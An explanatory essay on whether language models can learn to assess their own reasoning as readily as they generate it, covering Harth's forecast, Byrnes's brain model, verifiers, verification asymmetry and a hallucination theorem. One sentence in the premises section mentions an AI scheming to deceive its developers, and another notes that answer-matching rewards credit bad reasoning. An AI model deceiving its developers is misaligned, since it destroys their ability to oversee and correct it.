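# Can a language model's ability to judge its own reasoning be built as readily as its ability to produce reasoning?

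## What it means to produce a thought and to judge it

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text in reply to a request. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People now use them to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science, which takes two abilities. Thought generation is producing a candidate, which may be a next step, an idea or a finished answer. Thought assessment is judging whether the candidate is correct, or at least worth pursuing. An assessor is whatever does the judging, which may be a part of a brain, a separate program, or the same model that produced the candidate.

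The terms "generation" and "assessment" come from *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It describes generation in people as the unconscious work that makes ideas pop into the head, and assessment as the deliberate mulling over that follows. It argues that language models went from below human level to above it at generation within a few years, but that their assessment lags and will probably keep general AI (systems that match people across intellectual work) more than ten years away. That forecast depends heavily on how readily engineers can build assessment, now that they have built generation.

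### The seven-card puzzle

The essay illustrates the difference with a puzzle that early language models answered with an immediate wrong guess. Seven cards lie in a circle, each showing a number. Exactly four cards, all side by side, have two neighbours that match each other. The task is to name seven numbers that fit.

A solver might first propose that all the numbers are equal, 0-0-0-0-0-0-0. A quick check rules this out, because all seven cards then have two equal neighbours and the puzzle allows four. The solver might then change one card, giving 0-0-0-0-0-0-1. Cards 2 to 5 still have equal neighbours, as they should, and cards 1 and 6 now have different ones. But card 7 still lies between two zeros, so five cards have equal neighbours and this candidate fails too.

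These failures are useful because they show that each condition links only the two cards on either side of a given card, so adjacent cards need not match. That suggests alternating the numbers, as in 0-1-0-1-0-1-0. Cards 2 to 6 now have equal neighbours, which is again one card too many. Replacing the last 0 with a third number gives 0-1-0-1-0-1-2, which passes the check.

| Card | Number | Its neighbours | Result |
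|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 and 1 | different |
| 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | equal |
| 3 | 0 | 1 and 1 | equal |
| 4 | 1 | 0 and 0 | equal |
| 5 | 0 | 1 and 1 | equal |
| 6 | 1 | 0 and 2 | different |
| 7 | 2 | 1 and 0 | different |

Checking an answer takes the same seven comparisons every time and requires no ideas. Finding a solution is harder. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2 there are 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to fill the circle, and 42 of them are solutions (seven positions for the run of four, times six ways of assigning the three numbers), so a blind guess succeeds about once in 52 tries. Someone with no insight but a reliable check would still solve the puzzle before long. Without the check, the same guesses would eventually include a solution, but the guesser couldn't tell which one it was.

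The puzzle can also be solved without guessing, by writing seven different letters, A-B-C-D-E-F-G, and treating the four "equal neighbours" conditions as equations. If card 1 has equal neighbours, then G must equal B. Card 2 makes C equal A, and cards 3 and 4 fix D and E. The result is A-B-A-B-A-F-B, which is the solution above with the circle rotated by one card. When a procedure like this exists, whoever devised it has already done the judging. Most interesting problems have no such procedure, and many also lack an easy way to check the final answer. The solver then has to estimate how promising a half-finished attempt is, using what machine-learning researchers call a value function.

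### How a language model produces text, and what checks it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Germany is", to take the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

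$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This formula measures how likely a text is, given the patterns the model has learned, and a false sentence can be likely. A mistake also stays in the text, where every later token depends on it. Still, a model that writes one token at a time can look ahead. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes research in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude while it wrote a rhyming couplet. The researchers found that Claude was working towards the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the second line.

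Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example, adapted from real responses, in which models answer a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once wrote "sugar cube", then justified it by saying that white sugar looks dark in coffee. A model with a chain of thought listed three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), compared them with the lines of the riddle and chose the coffee bean. The second model appears to produce and judge answers in the same text, but the written comparison may not have decided its answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which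 passages that read like checking had little effect on the model's final answer.

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training a model attempts a problem, usually several times over, an automatic test scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of language models, introduced the name. Its scoring rule takes a problem $x$ and a response $y$:

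$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10, and with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started from. For school mathematics problems, the program simply extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the reference answer. Bad reasoning that ends in the right number earns the full reward. Developers have since made the method a standard part of training for tasks with checkable answers.

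In this arrangement, the rule judges from outside the model, and the model practices generating. It is therefore an open question whether the model also learns to judge.

The rule is an example of a verifier, a program or model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and returns a verdict or a score on correctness. The term covers very different things. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a program that looks for an exact match with the reference answer, one that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, one that runs code against test cases, and a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer and replies yes or no. That language model's task is mostly to compare the proposed answer with one given as correct. In *ScalePRM* (2025), by contrast, the judging model receives a mathematics problem and a worked solution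 with no reference answer. It has to write out reasons for and against each step and reach a verdict from its own reasoning alone. Only this second kind of judge uses the ability that the essay's forecast is about.

An answer key, in a broad sense, is any automatic test of correctness, such as a reference answer, a test suite or a program that checks formal proofs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the domains that have one. Such a test, or verifier, can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. The guide names only the first kind of failure. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out the second in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. For example, an exact-match program would reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". A verifier is therefore described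 by two numbers, the true acceptance rate, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Both are needed because a verifier that accepts every answer has a perfect true acceptance rate but can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### One network can do both

A single language model can both produce an answer and judge it. Given a problem and a proposed answer, it can write "correct" or "incorrect", and it predicts that word as it would any other token. Chen and colleagues use this to train copies of the same model in two ways, rewarding one copy for right answers and the other for right verdicts on its own answers. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* claims that language models have no specialised part for assessment, which is compatible with their having some ability to assess.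 Some engineers choose to use separate networks for the two tasks. Saeed, Tse and colleagues (2026), in *Can machines reason non-verbally?*, describe a system for outlining tumours on medical scans in which one neural network proposes outlines and another scores them.

The same network can be good at one of these abilities and bad at the other, and experiments have found this in both directions. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports on a small model that could not produce a single correct Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route through a set of connected points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Yet scores computed from the model's own token probabilities accurately separated correct routes from incorrect ones.

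In the opposite case, a model can produce the right answer but fails to spot a wrong one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small language models on word problems that involve adding two single-digit numbers. All four computed the sums without error. But when a worked solution contained the same mistake twice (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples), they had great difficulty flagging it, and one model got only about 12% of such cases right. *The Validation Gap* traces the checking to components in the lower and middle layers, which compare the digits in one place with the digits in another. The correct sum appears only in later layers, after that comparison. When the researchers copied the later layer's activity back into an early one, the model began to catch the repeated error, improving accuracy by around 81%.

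So that model contained the information needed for the judgement but did not use it. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found something similar in models that write chains of thought. A simple statistical probe could read from their internal activity whether an answer was correct, but the models used that information inefficiently. The arithmetic study covers only very simple sums and models of at most 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so these findings don't settle what the largest systems do. They do show that a model can fail to judge its reasoning even when it has the necessary parts. Sometimes only a connection between those parts is missing, and that may be much easier to add.

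### Three meanings of "as readily"

Whether a model's ability to judge reasoning can be built as readily as its ability to produce reasoning is three separate questions, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

Judgement might improve as a by-product when engineers train models to produce better answers or make them larger. Researchers can test this by improving production alone and measuring judgement before and after. Chen and colleagues did this with three small models, asking each to judge mathematics solutions that another model had written. After training to produce better answers, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely improved, from 45.6% correct verdicts to 46.0%, and the middle one got worse. The largest, with 7 billion, rose from 64.5% to 68.8%.

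Judgement might instead need its own training and respond to it about as well as production does. If so, a failure to improve unaided would mean some extra work for developers, which is a poor reason to expect a decade's delay. In the same experiment, training to judge ran for as many steps as training to answer and brought the smallest model to 62.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.5%, barely more than it had reached by learning to answer.

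On the hardest reading of the question, a model must judge reasoning where no answer key exists. Chen and colleagues could reward correct verdicts only because they already knew which answers were correct, so their method needs a key as much as ordinary training does. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) says a key limitation of current training is that rule-based rewards do not extend to complex tasks. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* describes a corresponding category of reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify, such as choosing a quiet bishop retreat in chess without a computer's help or deciding which neglected problem to work on.

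Human labels can sometimes replace an answer key. No rule defines the right outline of a tumour, for example, but Saeed and colleagues trained their scoring network on outlines from experts. After training on related tasks, it needed only 64 labelled examples for each new one. This works where experts exist and more or less agree. For a new research direction, there may be no such experts. Without them or an answer key, it is hard to train an assessor, or even to establish that one assessor is better than another.

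## The argument that language models produce thoughts but have no part that judges them

The claim that language models have no part that judges their thoughts goes back to a comparison between their writing and the thinking of people who aren't paying attention. In 2019, OpenAI published samples of text written by its model GPT-2. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, reported that the samples looked entirely normal when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she read them with focus. One read like a scientific press release and another like a fantasy novel.

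The sentences in these samples sound right one after another, but they contradict common knowledge or what the text has already stated. The press release announced a new species called Ovid's Unicorn, supposedly named for its distinctive horn, but Ovid was a Roman poet, and in the next sentence the animals had four horns. In the fantasy story, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Another sample gave the size of a human brain as one and a half cubic centimetres.

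Some of Constantin's acquaintances could find nothing wrong with GPT-2's samples even when she asked them to look for flaws, and she herself missed the flaws in a passage about video games, a subject that bores her. She suspected that much of human talk, like GPT-2's text, comes from a sense of which words tend to go together. She hypothesized that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition, but that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were mostly beyond it.

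Her evidence was introspection and a handful of samples that OpenAI had picked for their quality, and the blunders came from a 2019 model. But in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (February 2025), Rafael Harth still considered her comparison the central insight about language models, even though the newest ones could by then write out a long solution and check it. He also claimed that people have a part for judging thoughts and language models don't.

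### Byrnes's model of the brain

Harth refers readers to Steven Byrnes for the idea that the brain produces and judges thoughts by different processes. Byrnes studies how the brain chooses thoughts and actions and what that implies for the safety of AI with a similar design. He divides the work of producing and judging thoughts among three parts.

The thought generator corresponds roughly to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It receives information from the senses and a signal about how good the current thought is, and produces thoughts, which are patterns of activity across much of the cortex. The thoughts it can produce depend on what the person perceives and knows. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat there but can't think she is seeing one.

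Hundreds or thousands of thought assessors take that activity as input. Each is a circuit that has learned to predict one signal. For example, one predicts a sweet taste from the thought "I'm going to eat candy right now", and another predicts tears from the thought of kittens shivering in the rain. Together the predictions form a scorecard that reduces a complicated thought to a few standard quantities.

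The scorecard goes to the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem and follows rules that genes have mostly fixed. It combines the scorecard with information such as pain and hunger. It then sends hormones and movement commands, and returns an overall rating of the thought, called valence. A thought with high valence grows stronger and can take control of behaviour. If the valence is very negative, the generator drops the thought and produces another.

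One assessor predicts the valence itself, so it serves as a value function. The steering subsystem can adopt this prediction or override it. For example, an animal that badly needs salt may go after something salty even though the assessor predicts, from past experience, that it will be unpleasant. The steering subsystem also sends the actual signals back to the assessors, which learn from their prediction errors.

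People compare plans by running this loop several times. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead. Both thoughts use many of the same neurons, so the brain can't hold them at once and has to produce and rate them one at a time.

Byrnes argues that the brain would keep rating courses of action separate from generating them. One learning process estimates how good a course of action is, and another finds courses of action that get a high estimate. If the second process could also adjust the estimates, it would learn to rate everything as excellent. This is a good reason to train the two abilities on separate signals, but not a reason to think they need different kinds of network. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, copies of the same language model learned from either signal, and both signals came from an answer key that neither copy could alter.

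Harth's argument requires more from the brain than Byrnes's model provides. Byrnes's assessors predict things like tastes and tears, and valence indicates whether a thought is worth keeping, not whether it is true. The assessors also work automatically on every thought, whereas assessment in Harth's sense is slow and deliberate. In Byrnes's model, that kind of assessment would take many rounds of generating and rating thoughts, and the generator would do much of the work. Byrnes also says that the model is what he currently believes, not a consensus among neuroscientists.

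### Whether language models solved only the easy part

One reader asked Byrnes whether a language model might be a thought generator with no part that judges its thoughts. The reader suggested that such a system would write reasonable-sounding text until it eventually failed badly, which seemed a decent description of the models of the time. If judging thoughts was the harder half of the problem, language models were a much smaller step towards general AI than many people had argued.

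Byrnes doubted this. He replied that a program that learns to reproduce human writing is presumably learning to imitate the whole brain, including the assessors and the steering subsystem. He imagined replacing those two parts with a constant signal that every thought is good. The resulting person would talk with no inhibitions, which he compared with a manic episode, but language models don't write like that.

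The reader answered that a model's inhibitions needn't correspond to a person's. A model with no assessor could imitate an unrealistically careful writer as easily as a reckless one. That seems right, and it weakens Byrnes's proposed test, because a cautious tone can be just another pattern the model learned from text. His point about imitation is harder to dismiss. Writers delete many of their bad ideas before anyone sees them, so a model trained on published text learns from thoughts that have already passed somebody's judgement. It may pick up some of that judgement, or it may learn only what approved text looks like. GPT-2's unicorns suggest that the appearance of approved text was most of what that model had learned.

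### Harth's four premises

Harth begins with a view that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, helped to spread. On this view, the brains of the least and most intelligent people differ so little in design that an AI should pass from below human level to above it extremely quickly. Harth thinks this was basically correct about generating thoughts but wrong about intelligence as a whole.

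His first premise is that human intellectual work depends on two functionally distinct components, one that generates thoughts and one that assesses them. This is a claim about brains, so experiments on language models cannot confirm it.

The second premise is that language models have only the generator and no specialised part that assesses what it produces. Harth says his essay is mainly about whether they can manage without one. He says that models are bad at introspection and have more trouble with what they wrote thirty seconds ago than with their training data, and he treats both as signs that the part is missing.

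Researchers can test this premise by looking inside a model. Engineers don't design a separate assessor into an ordinary language model, but a trained model may contain one anyway, because training can produce specialised parts that nobody designed. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues found components in small models that checked arithmetic, although they did it badly.

The third premise is that improving generation alone brings diminishing returns. Harth adds that most tests of intelligence hide this because they mainly measure generation. He recalls that on the last IQ test he took, he got most answers immediately or not at all, so mulling over the questions made little difference. He believes that most AI benchmarks likewise involve only a little assessment.

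This is also a claim about models that a benchmark could in principle test, but Harth makes testing it difficult. When a reader asked him to name a benchmark and make predictions, he replied that he didn't know of one that measured the right thing, and that essentially all benchmarks test the easiest of the three types of reasoning he distinguishes. Because he discounts most good results in advance, he needs to specify which results would count against his argument, but his essay only hints at them.

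The fourth premise is that long chains of dependent steps, which Harth calls sequential reasoning, require assessment. He grants that a generator can in principle produce such a chain by writing step A, reading the problem together with A, writing step B, and so on. But one wrong step ruins everything after it. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of twenty steps has only about a 36% chance of being entirely right. Harth thinks that relatively few problems need such chains, but that general AI has to solve them because they include hard research. They also include any scheme by which an AI might deceive its developers.

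A reader objected that people also make mistakes after a few steps unless they have paper, a whiteboard or colleagues. The reply was that someone who works on a problem for a month takes many wrong steps, but these barely affect the final result as long as a reliable process corrects them. This states the premise better than the essay does because it emphasizes how reliably a thinker catches errors, which researchers can measure in a language model without settling how the brain does it.

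### Four attempts at one puzzle

Harth illustrates the history of sequential reasoning with the seven-card puzzle. He reports the first transcript from each model, so he could not pick the ones that suited him.

| Model | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | Guessed an answer immediately | Wrong |
| GPT-4 after the update of June 2023 | Wrote a chain of reasoning | Wrong, though it occasionally succeeded on other attempts |
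| DeepSeek without its R1 reasoning model | Wrote a very long chain, checked its conclusions and started again | Found the key idea several times, then gave a wrong answer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Also wrote a very long chain | Correct |

Harth divides this history into three stages. The earliest models guessed. From the June 2023 update up to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, models wrote out a chain of reasoning if a problem seemed to need one. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, and the DeepSeek models added systematic checks, and went back and tried again when a check failed. Unusually, he considers the June 2023 update a bigger step than the one from GPT-4 to o1.

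A few transcripts of one puzzle can't establish a trend, and these models are now old. But in the third attempt, the model checked its work at length, found the right idea more than once and still submitted a wrong answer, so extensive visible checking didn't give it reliable judgement. R1's success is awkward for the argument, because R1 has no specialised assessor on Harth's account, yet it solved a problem that he chose because it requires sequential reasoning. He accepts that AI companies' tremendous effort to get this ability out of a generator has begun to work.

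The puzzle is also a very favourable case because its solutions are easy to check. Harth next considers reasoning that has no such easy check.

### Reasoning that is hard to verify and concepts that are new

Harth uses an idea from Byrnes to distinguish three types of sequential reasoning, each of which contains the next. Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, such as working out which cards in the puzzle must match, or calculating that a chess move loses. Type B is sequential reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify. Type C is the invention of a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about. His example is dietary fibre, a single term that covers many molecules and makes nutrition easier to discuss.

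In early 2025, Harth thought models could do a little type A reasoning, were arguably worse at type B and worse still at type C. He admits the boundaries are uncertain. A model that plays chess probably does some type B reasoning, though it was trained on a great many games. Models that attempted the card puzzle labelled the cards by whether their neighbours matched, which might count as inventing a concept, but their training data contained countless examples of labelling things.

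Harth considers type C the key to long research projects. He argues that people are remarkably bad at following long chains of steps, and that they manage because a good concept packs many steps into one. As an example, he gives a two-sentence proof by the model GPT-4o of a theorem about abelian groups, a basic structure in algebra. The proof is short because it relies on powerful ideas that mathematicians had already developed, such as Pontryagin duality. He estimates that they had already done 99% of the work.

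A comment under the essay takes this further, arguing that people learn concepts by building on earlier ones. Children learn addition, then multiplication, then the laws that connect them. Even using tools and getting around in the world requires many layers of such concepts. Language models can use the concepts humans gave them, but the commenter suspects they couldn't have developed those concepts from scratch, and doesn't expect them to gain that ability without a change in the basic approach to AI.

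Harth's own position is less absolute. He thinks that progress on type A reveals something about type C, although type C may be qualitatively harder. He also mentions that while a model works on a problem, its internal activity changes but its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. A new concept can therefore last only as long as it remains in the text the model is reading, and a long project would need a great deal of such text. Harth regards this technical obstacle as minor compared with the difficulty of judging whether the concept is any good.

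The inheritance argument is persuasive about history, but it applies to people as well as language models. A mathematician who uses Pontryagin duality has also inherited most of the work, and very few people ever add a concept of that importance. The essay doesn't include a fair test, which would require giving people and models the same inherited concepts and comparing what each could add.

In the most speculative part of the essay, Harth proposes that people differ in "philosophical intelligence", meaning skill at problems for which there is no clearly relevant training data. Examples include choosing a career or a research direction. In his experience, a language model answers such questions by summarizing popular opinion and can't tell the good ideas in it from the bad ones. He would be alarmed if a model correctly told him that a prevailing view was wrong. He concedes that he may only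 be measuring whether people agree with him, and he asks readers to keep this part separate from the rest.

### From the premises to a forecast

Harth turns this into a forecast by imagining a scale that counts how many consecutive steps a thinker can take. He puts o3 and DeepSeek at four. General AI would have to outperform what a smart person can work out in ten years, which he says involves a lot of steps. He estimates that general AI is more than ten years away even if progress continues smoothly, and perhaps fifteen, though he says he doesn't know. Counting from the essay's date, that means after early 2035 and perhaps around 2040.

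He says he made up the numbers on the scale, and that getting from zero steps to one may have been more than half of the total difficulty. He agrees that his account of generation and assessment is vague and that his central claim is weakly supported, and says a proper defence would take more than 20,000 words. He also allows that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to a thousand within two years.

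The forecast depends on how many steps a model gains per year and how many steps ten years of human research contain, but the scale includes neither number. Without them, "more than ten years" is an intuition that many steps remain. Someone could accept all four premises and still expect general AI much sooner.

### Objections and replies

Several readers rejected the idea that assessment is unlike anything models have learned so far. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, already handle games, images and language. One reader asked why judging thoughts should be different, and added that the human brain doesn't use two completely different architectures. Harth replied that he thinks the brain does use two very different algorithms, but that he wasn't trying to justify this in the essay, and that rejecting his conclusion on those grounds was completely fair.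 He argued that his account deserves some credit for explaining why language models weren't already superhuman. This is weak evidence, since a lack of practice on long tasks would explain the same thing.

Another reader argued that the same system that produces ideas can also judge them if it is used differently. A language model may judge ideas poorly when simply asked to, but do much better when a program leads it through several rounds of criticism. The reader's example was Google's AI co-scientist, which used an older model to propose medical hypotheses and weed out the weak ones. The reader still thought that models might struggle to judge ideas as well as people do, and had lengthened their forecast partly for that reason.

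A reader also objected on economic grounds. If assessment is the main barrier to general AI, companies will recognise this, assign their best researchers to it and spend billions of dollars, so the reader found it implausible that they would need a decade. Harth replied by asking when to start counting. AI research began in 1956 and the transformer arrived 61 years later, so by the same reasoning the equivalent insight for assessment would take about 61 years. He didn't think this was right, but he thought it equally wrong to start counting in 2019, when AI first somewhat resembled general intelligence.

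The retort shows that nobody knows how long an unknown insight will take, but it fails as an estimate because the field was small and its computers were slow for most of those 61 years. The readers pointed out that investment over the next couple of years could match all previous spending on AI, and that engineers developed the transformer about as soon as they had the computing power to use it. Money should help most where researchers can tell whether an assessor is improving. They can tell for type A problems with an answer key, and Chen and colleagues made their smallest model a much better judge of these without a new architecture. Researchers lack a test of improvement for type B problems, and a large budget doesn't supply one.

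Harth and a critic agreed that much depends on the brain. The critic thought that the cortex is mostly uniform, with very little special machinery for assessment. Harth thought that it has a great deal, and said that he probably wouldn't consider assessment so difficult otherwise. The idea of a uniform cortex is old. *How uniform is the neocortex?* describes it as the hypothesis that the whole neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for perception, language and higher thought, is made of one kind of general-purpose module. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, contrasted it with the view that the brain has separate algorithms for vision, language and planning. He has since warned readers that the piece contains mistakes.

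There is little evidence on whether the cortex is uniform. Supporters argue that the few million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated were too short for evolution to invent a new kind of thinking, so deliberate reasoning probably came from enlarging what was already there. But when Sevilla and Villalobos, in *Survey on cortical uniformity*, asked a small group of experts how far knowledge of one area of the cortex would carry over to the others, all of them seemed to expect that even a rough understanding would require studying each area closely.

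Resolving this dispute wouldn't settle Harth's first premise. In Byrnes's model, the cortex generates thoughts, while important assessors lie outside it, for example in the striatum, deep in the brain. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the brain could still have specialised machinery for rating thoughts. Such machinery would support Harth's division, but it wouldn't show that the machinery is hard to build or that a language model needs a copy of it.

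Harth noticed in the long transcripts that DeepSeek kept rechecking steps it had already got right. He took this as a sign that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument. He therefore disputed the prediction that the length of tasks models can complete will keep doubling at regular intervals. A reader offered a simpler explanation. DeepSeek-R1's training did not reward shorter reasoning, so the model had no incentive to stop. A student who finishes a three-hour exam in one hour would sensibly spend the other two checking. Researchers can test this explanation by penalising length during training and seeing whether accuracy falls. Until someone does so for the model in question, the amount of rechecking is weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

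The objection that does most damage to the forecast accepts the diagnosis. If generation is far ahead of assessment, then even a modest improvement in assessment might release a great deal of ability that is already there. Harth gives no formula, but a simple one with the diminishing returns he describes shows the effect. Let $g$ stand for generation, $a$ for assessment and $P$ for overall performance:

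$$P=\sqrt{g\,a}$$

With $g=100$ and $a=1$, performance is 10. Doubling either generation or assessment raises it to about 14, but that takes 100 more units of generation or only one more unit of assessment. Because the units are arbitrary, the example doesn't measure how much effort either improvement would take. It does show that when assessment lags behind generation, this can be a reason to expect slow progress until someone improves assessment and fast progress afterwards.

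The reader who raised this possibility saw no great difference between reasoning for three steps and for a thousand. The reader thought both could come from training that compares many attempts at a problem and reinforces the ways of breaking it up that most reliably lead to correct answers. That method works only where something can identify the correct answers, so it applies more clearly to type A than to type B. Harth responded that people tend to misjudge which abilities are difficult. They used to expect AI to be good at reasoning and bad at creativity and humour, and language models had turned out nearly the reverse. But he accepted that whether sequential reasoning is a single trick might be mostly settled in as little as two or three years.

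## Is judging an answer easier than producing one? Results from mathematics

Harth expects judging thoughts to be the harder ability to build, yet in his seven-card puzzle, checking an answer was the easy part. Many problems with easily checked answers belong to a class that computer scientists call NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

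One such question is whether 391 has a factor between 2 and 20. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 before finding that 17 goes into 391 exactly 23 times. Confirming the answer takes only one multiplication, 17 × 23 = 391. With two more digits, the search can take ten times as long, while the multiplication takes only slightly longer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second. The security of the internet depends on this difference.

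Nobody has proved that finding answers to NP problems must be hard. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve quickly, and most researchers believe that some NP problems are outside P. If they are wrong, a fast method exists for every problem in NP, including factoring.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by an AI researcher, treats the difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking the solution as one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works well. Its examples include Sudoku puzzles and the Instagram website, which took a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly see is working. The Instagram example is less convincing, because a user can see in a minute that photos load but can't see whether the site leaks passwords.

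### Answers without a short check

By definition, NP includes only problems with quick checks, so checking looks easy there. A small change to a question can remove the quick check. Suppose a driver has to visit 20 cities and return home, and someone proposes a route of 950 kilometres. Anyone can add up the distances and confirm that the route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Confirming that it is the shortest possible route is harder, because the claim covers all 19!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Good programs rule out most of them without listing them, but no known kind of evidence for the claim stays short for every map. Similarly, the claim that a quiet bishop retreat is the best move in a chess position covers every reply and every answer to each reply.

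John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, rejects the general rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a word and end. But no method can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it stops. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether this program would ever stop.

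Critics have replied that the trivial program is also trivial to check. Checking is hard because the checker has to handle any program submitted, while the author can choose which one to write. The job is much easier if the checker may send back any program that is unclear. The checker could also require the author to prove that the program stops.

How hard an answer is to check can depend heavily on what the author supplies with it. Anyone who starts with the primes 17 and 23 can produce a product of two primes, 391, with one multiplication. A checker who receives only 391 must find the factors to confirm that it is such a product. If the author also sends the factors, the check is easy. A language model's chain of thought could help a judge in the same way, if it contains the reasons the answer is right.

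Software security gives both sides some support. If someone points out a specific hole in a program, others can usually confirm it by attacking the program. Confirming that a program has no holes is much harder, particularly if its author wanted to hide one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this issue. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, which would make it practical to delegate a lot of work to others. Neither view follows from the mathematics, because whether checking is easier than solving depends on the problem.

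### Why a producer of few errors must be able to recognise some

The results so far concern how many steps a program needs once somebody has written it. A language model has to learn from examples, so the relevant question is whether it can learn to judge as easily as it learns to produce. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) proves a theorem that connects the two abilities. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

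They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that a model has trained on valid texts alone. They then give it a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training texts. The other half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. The model doesn't give its verdicts in words. The researchers count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. The theorem is

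$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is invalid, and err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of training texts above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof has two cases, one for each way of misclassifying a text. An error that the model accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the model rejects are twice as common in the training data as in the test. A model with a small δ puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training data does. The valid texts there can account for only a little of it, at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest has to go to errors.

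For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test items, its error rate when answering is at least 19.5% minus δ. With a δ of 2 percentage points, the minimum is about 17%.

The bound is nearly exact for a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the correct date, which makes up half of the test. If the training data always states the date, δ is zero and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

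A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, even if it can't tell one date from another. The theorem allows this because the model's output looks nothing like the training data, which makes δ very large. Kalai and his co-authors show that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The theorem may therefore constrain finished products less than the models they start from.

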